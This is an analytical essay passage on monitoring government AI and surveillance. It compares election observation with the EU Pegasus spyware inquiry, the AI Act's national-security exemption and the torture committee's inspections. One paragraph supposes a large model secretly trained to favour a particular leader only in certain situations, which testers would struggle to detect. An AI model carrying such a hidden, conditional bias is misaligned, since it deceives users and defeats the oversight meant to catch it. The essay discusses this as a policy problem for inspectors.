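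Estonia's system also has a safeguard that a surveillance system lacks, because voters take part and may notice that something is wrong. In 2023 ODIHR described an attack in which a doctored voting application crashes after sending a false vote and then deceives the voter who tries again. If one voter in 100 reports the crash, an attacker who alters 1,000 votes has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting no reports, or about one in 23,000. People identified by a street camera notice nothing, so identifying more of them doesn't make a report more likely.

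Checking software also takes time. ODIHR's reports on Estonia came out every four years, and the country made a major change to its system between two of them. ODIHR suggests that observers ask whether they can confirm that the system in use is the certified one, for instance by checking a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered a file. In the ministry's case the signature would still match, because officials changed only the list of faces, which they could do in minutes, and left the program alone.

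Newer AI systems are also harder to inspect. Observers can follow each step of a vote-counting program by reading its source code, but the code of a large AI model reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers set during training. If someone had trained the model to favour a particular leader, testers might have to guess the situation in which it would do so.

### What governments told the spyware inquiry

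Spyware is more like the ministry's cameras than voting software is, because governments use it in secret. It lets them read a phone's messages, follow its location and switch on its microphone without the owner knowing. In July 2021 journalists and researchers published an investigation that drew on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers. The numbers were possible targets of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The following March the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry.

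Under the European Parliament's *Rule 215*, such a committee may request documents, invite witnesses and visit member states. It cannot force a government to answer. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the committee sent questionnaires to all 27 member states and got little useful information back, and that Hungary's justice minister repeatedly refused to meet committee members. In a speech that *Die EU muss handeln und Staatstrojaner kontrollieren* reproduces, the committee's rapporteur could name only five governments that had replied. Polish ministries declined to meet its delegation in Warsaw. Many states cited secrecy laws, and some invoked national security, which the EU's founding treaty leaves to each member state.

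The European Commission, the EU's executive, received more answers when it wrote to every member state in December 2022 to ask which authorities could use spyware, under what law and with what safeguards. The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) records that a large majority had replied by March 2023. Governments were evidently more willing to describe their rules than to discuss their targets. The Commission set no date for finishing its assessment of the replies.

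Private companies held much of the missing evidence. NSO disclosed that it had sold its products to 22 users in 14 member states and ended its contracts with two countries, but would not name the two. Most people assumed they were Poland and Hungary, but the committee could not confirm this. Israel, which licensed most of the exports, shared nothing about the customers either. Matic, the Warsaw firm through which the Polish state had bought Pegasus, also refused to meet the committee. An election supplier may be just as secretive, but observers can still watch people use its machines.

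Some of the best evidence came from Poland's public accounts. The European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) describes how the government denied buying Pegasus spyware, then admitted it in January 2022. That month Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, a senator who had once headed the state audit office, showed two invoices to a Senate committee. The audit office had found evidence of the purchase in 2018 while checking a Justice Ministry fund for victims of crime, which had paid 25 million zlotys for the spyware. The Polish parliament's finance committee had approved a change to the fund's plan, and its members later said nobody had mentioned spyware.

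Poland's opposition had a Senate majority and could open an inquiry there, much as opposition parties help expose election fraud. But it had something to investigate because researchers had found traces of Pegasus on phones in Poland. People can give their phones to an expert to examine, but someone whom a street camera has identified has nothing to hand over. Opposition parties may also be less eager to expose a system they hope to control after the next election than to expose ballot stuffing, which immediately loses them seats.

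The inquiry concluded that there was ample evidence of governments using spyware for political purposes. Yet Cook's *EU lawmakers warn of Hungary, Poland spyware abuses* reports that its members admitted they had found no "smoking gun". Both statements can be true because the committee could show that states had bought spyware and that it had infected critics' phones, but could seldom show who gave the order. In Spain, it counted 47 cases in which nobody could establish who had authorised the surveillance.

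One member also told Euronews that national interests had tried to influence, delay and even block the inquiry's work (*Report by MEPs urges stricter regulation for spyware across EU*, 2023). Still, the committee adopted its findings by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, and the full Parliament passed the recommendations by 411 votes to 97. The recommendations included an EU Tech Lab, an independent institute that would examine people's devices and investigate surveillance (European Parliament, *Spyware*).

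The effect on governments has been small. EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service, reported that the EU's Media Freedom Act now protects journalists' devices against spyware. But a year later EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, still criticised the lack of uniform EU rules. In *Two years after PEGA*, Hannah Neumann, a German Green member of the Parliament, accuses the member states of using national security as a pretext to block progress.

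The Venice Commission needed no access to secret systems for its *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* of spyware, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of PACE's president. Its secretariat collected information about national laws, such as whether they allow spyware in criminal or intelligence investigations, from the Commission's members and public sources. This information can establish what the law allows a government to do with spyware, but not how often the government uses it or against whom.

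### How AI laws treat national security

The EU's AI Act of 2024 seems at first to cover the ministry's cameras. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with a few exceptions, such as searching for missing people. The ministry's original purpose could therefore be lawful, but searching live for people because they had attended a rally would not be. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser, but police still need authorisation and a link to a criminal case. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take full effect, a national regulator will be able to demand documents about the software. The public will see less, because states register police systems in a closed section of the EU's database.

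However, the Act does not apply to AI systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. A system with mixed uses remains covered. A ministry that wanted to escape the Act would therefore have reason to run two copies, one for the police to find missing children and another for the security service to identify protesters. The regulator could inspect the first and find nothing wrong. The ministry would have moved its surveillance of protesters into an exempt legal category, which would be easier than moving voters between villages.

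The Act also gives the European Commission new powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can write text, analyse documents and do many other tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine the company. These powers concern what the company puts on the market, and they don't allow the Commission to inspect what a ministry has asked a model to do. Many face-recognition programs are not general-purpose models. A government could also train its own system, or modify a model that anyone can download.

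The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. States report to one another on how they carry out the convention, but nobody has a right to inspect.

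Invoking national security does not free a government from all other law. The spyware committee stressed a 2020 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But the AI Act's exemption is itself part of EU law, so the judgment does not remove it. The case also concerned orders to telecommunications companies, and the Court left surveillance that a state carries out without such orders mainly to national law. A protester who learned that the police had identified her could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights, as Glukhin did.

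### A committee with a right of entry

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, another Council of Europe body, has the access that the spyware inquiry lacked. Under a 1987 treaty, its members can visit any place where a public authority holds people against their will. After notifying the government, they can come at any time without an invitation. They may move around the building freely, speak to detainees in private and ask for any information they need. A government can object to a visit only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds such as national defence or public safety, and must then try to agree on other arrangements that let the committee do its work.

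Governments accept this partly because the committee normally works in confidence. It sends its report to the government and publishes it only if the government agrees, which most do. If a government refuses to co-operate or to improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds majority. It did so several times over Chechnya, and in 2024 over Azerbaijan. These statements embarrass a government but cannot compel it to act. Russia began to withdraw from the treaty in 2025.

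ODIHR's observers refuse secrecy to protect their right to publish, while the torture committee accepts it in exchange for entry. The committee's arrangement suits classified systems better, but a right of entry would reveal much less in a server room than in a prison. A prison has a known address, a doctor can examine bruises, and a prisoner knows that a guard beat him. Inspectors of the ministry's cameras would have to find out which systems existed, including any that the ministry had not mentioned, and rely on logs that officials might have edited. They would need the committee's right to demand information more than its right of entry.

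### Does the analogy mislead?

The case against the analogy is that it makes people expect too much from an inspection. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that the ministry is tracking protesters, and that inspectors would detect tracking one time in ten. If the inspectors report finding nothing, the probability falls only to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). With inspectors who would detect it nine times in ten, it would fall to about 9 percent. The incumbent could quote either report with equal confidence. On this view, a weak AI monitor would be worse than none, because it would help the incumbent look innocent, as a low-quality monitor does at an election.

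Defenders of the comparison can answer that election observers have never seen everything either. In Hungary they relied partly on interviews, published decisions and measurements of television coverage. Similar indirect evidence exists for AI, such as the Polish invoices, which came from an ordinary audit. Foreign observation of elections once seemed improper too, and monitors in both fields face the same political problem of winning access and trust.

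The comparison holds for that political problem but is weak on detection. Hyde's account of why governments invite observers suggests another difference, which may be the most serious. Refusing election observers looks suspicious only because honest governments lose little by inviting them. In the earlier worked example, an honest incumbent gained a net 95 from inviting observers. Opening a security system to monitors harms an honest government more, because criminals and foreign spies might learn what the system can do. If that harm lowers its payoff by another 120, the honest government ends up at 95 − 120 = −25 and refuses. Dishonest governments can then refuse too without attracting suspicion.

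If a monitor could protect the secrets well enough to reduce the extra loss to 30, the honest government would gain 65 and might invite the monitor. Many governments admit the torture committee's inspectors on confidential terms. But their prisons hold few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, and no government has yet offered outsiders similar access to its intelligence service's AI.
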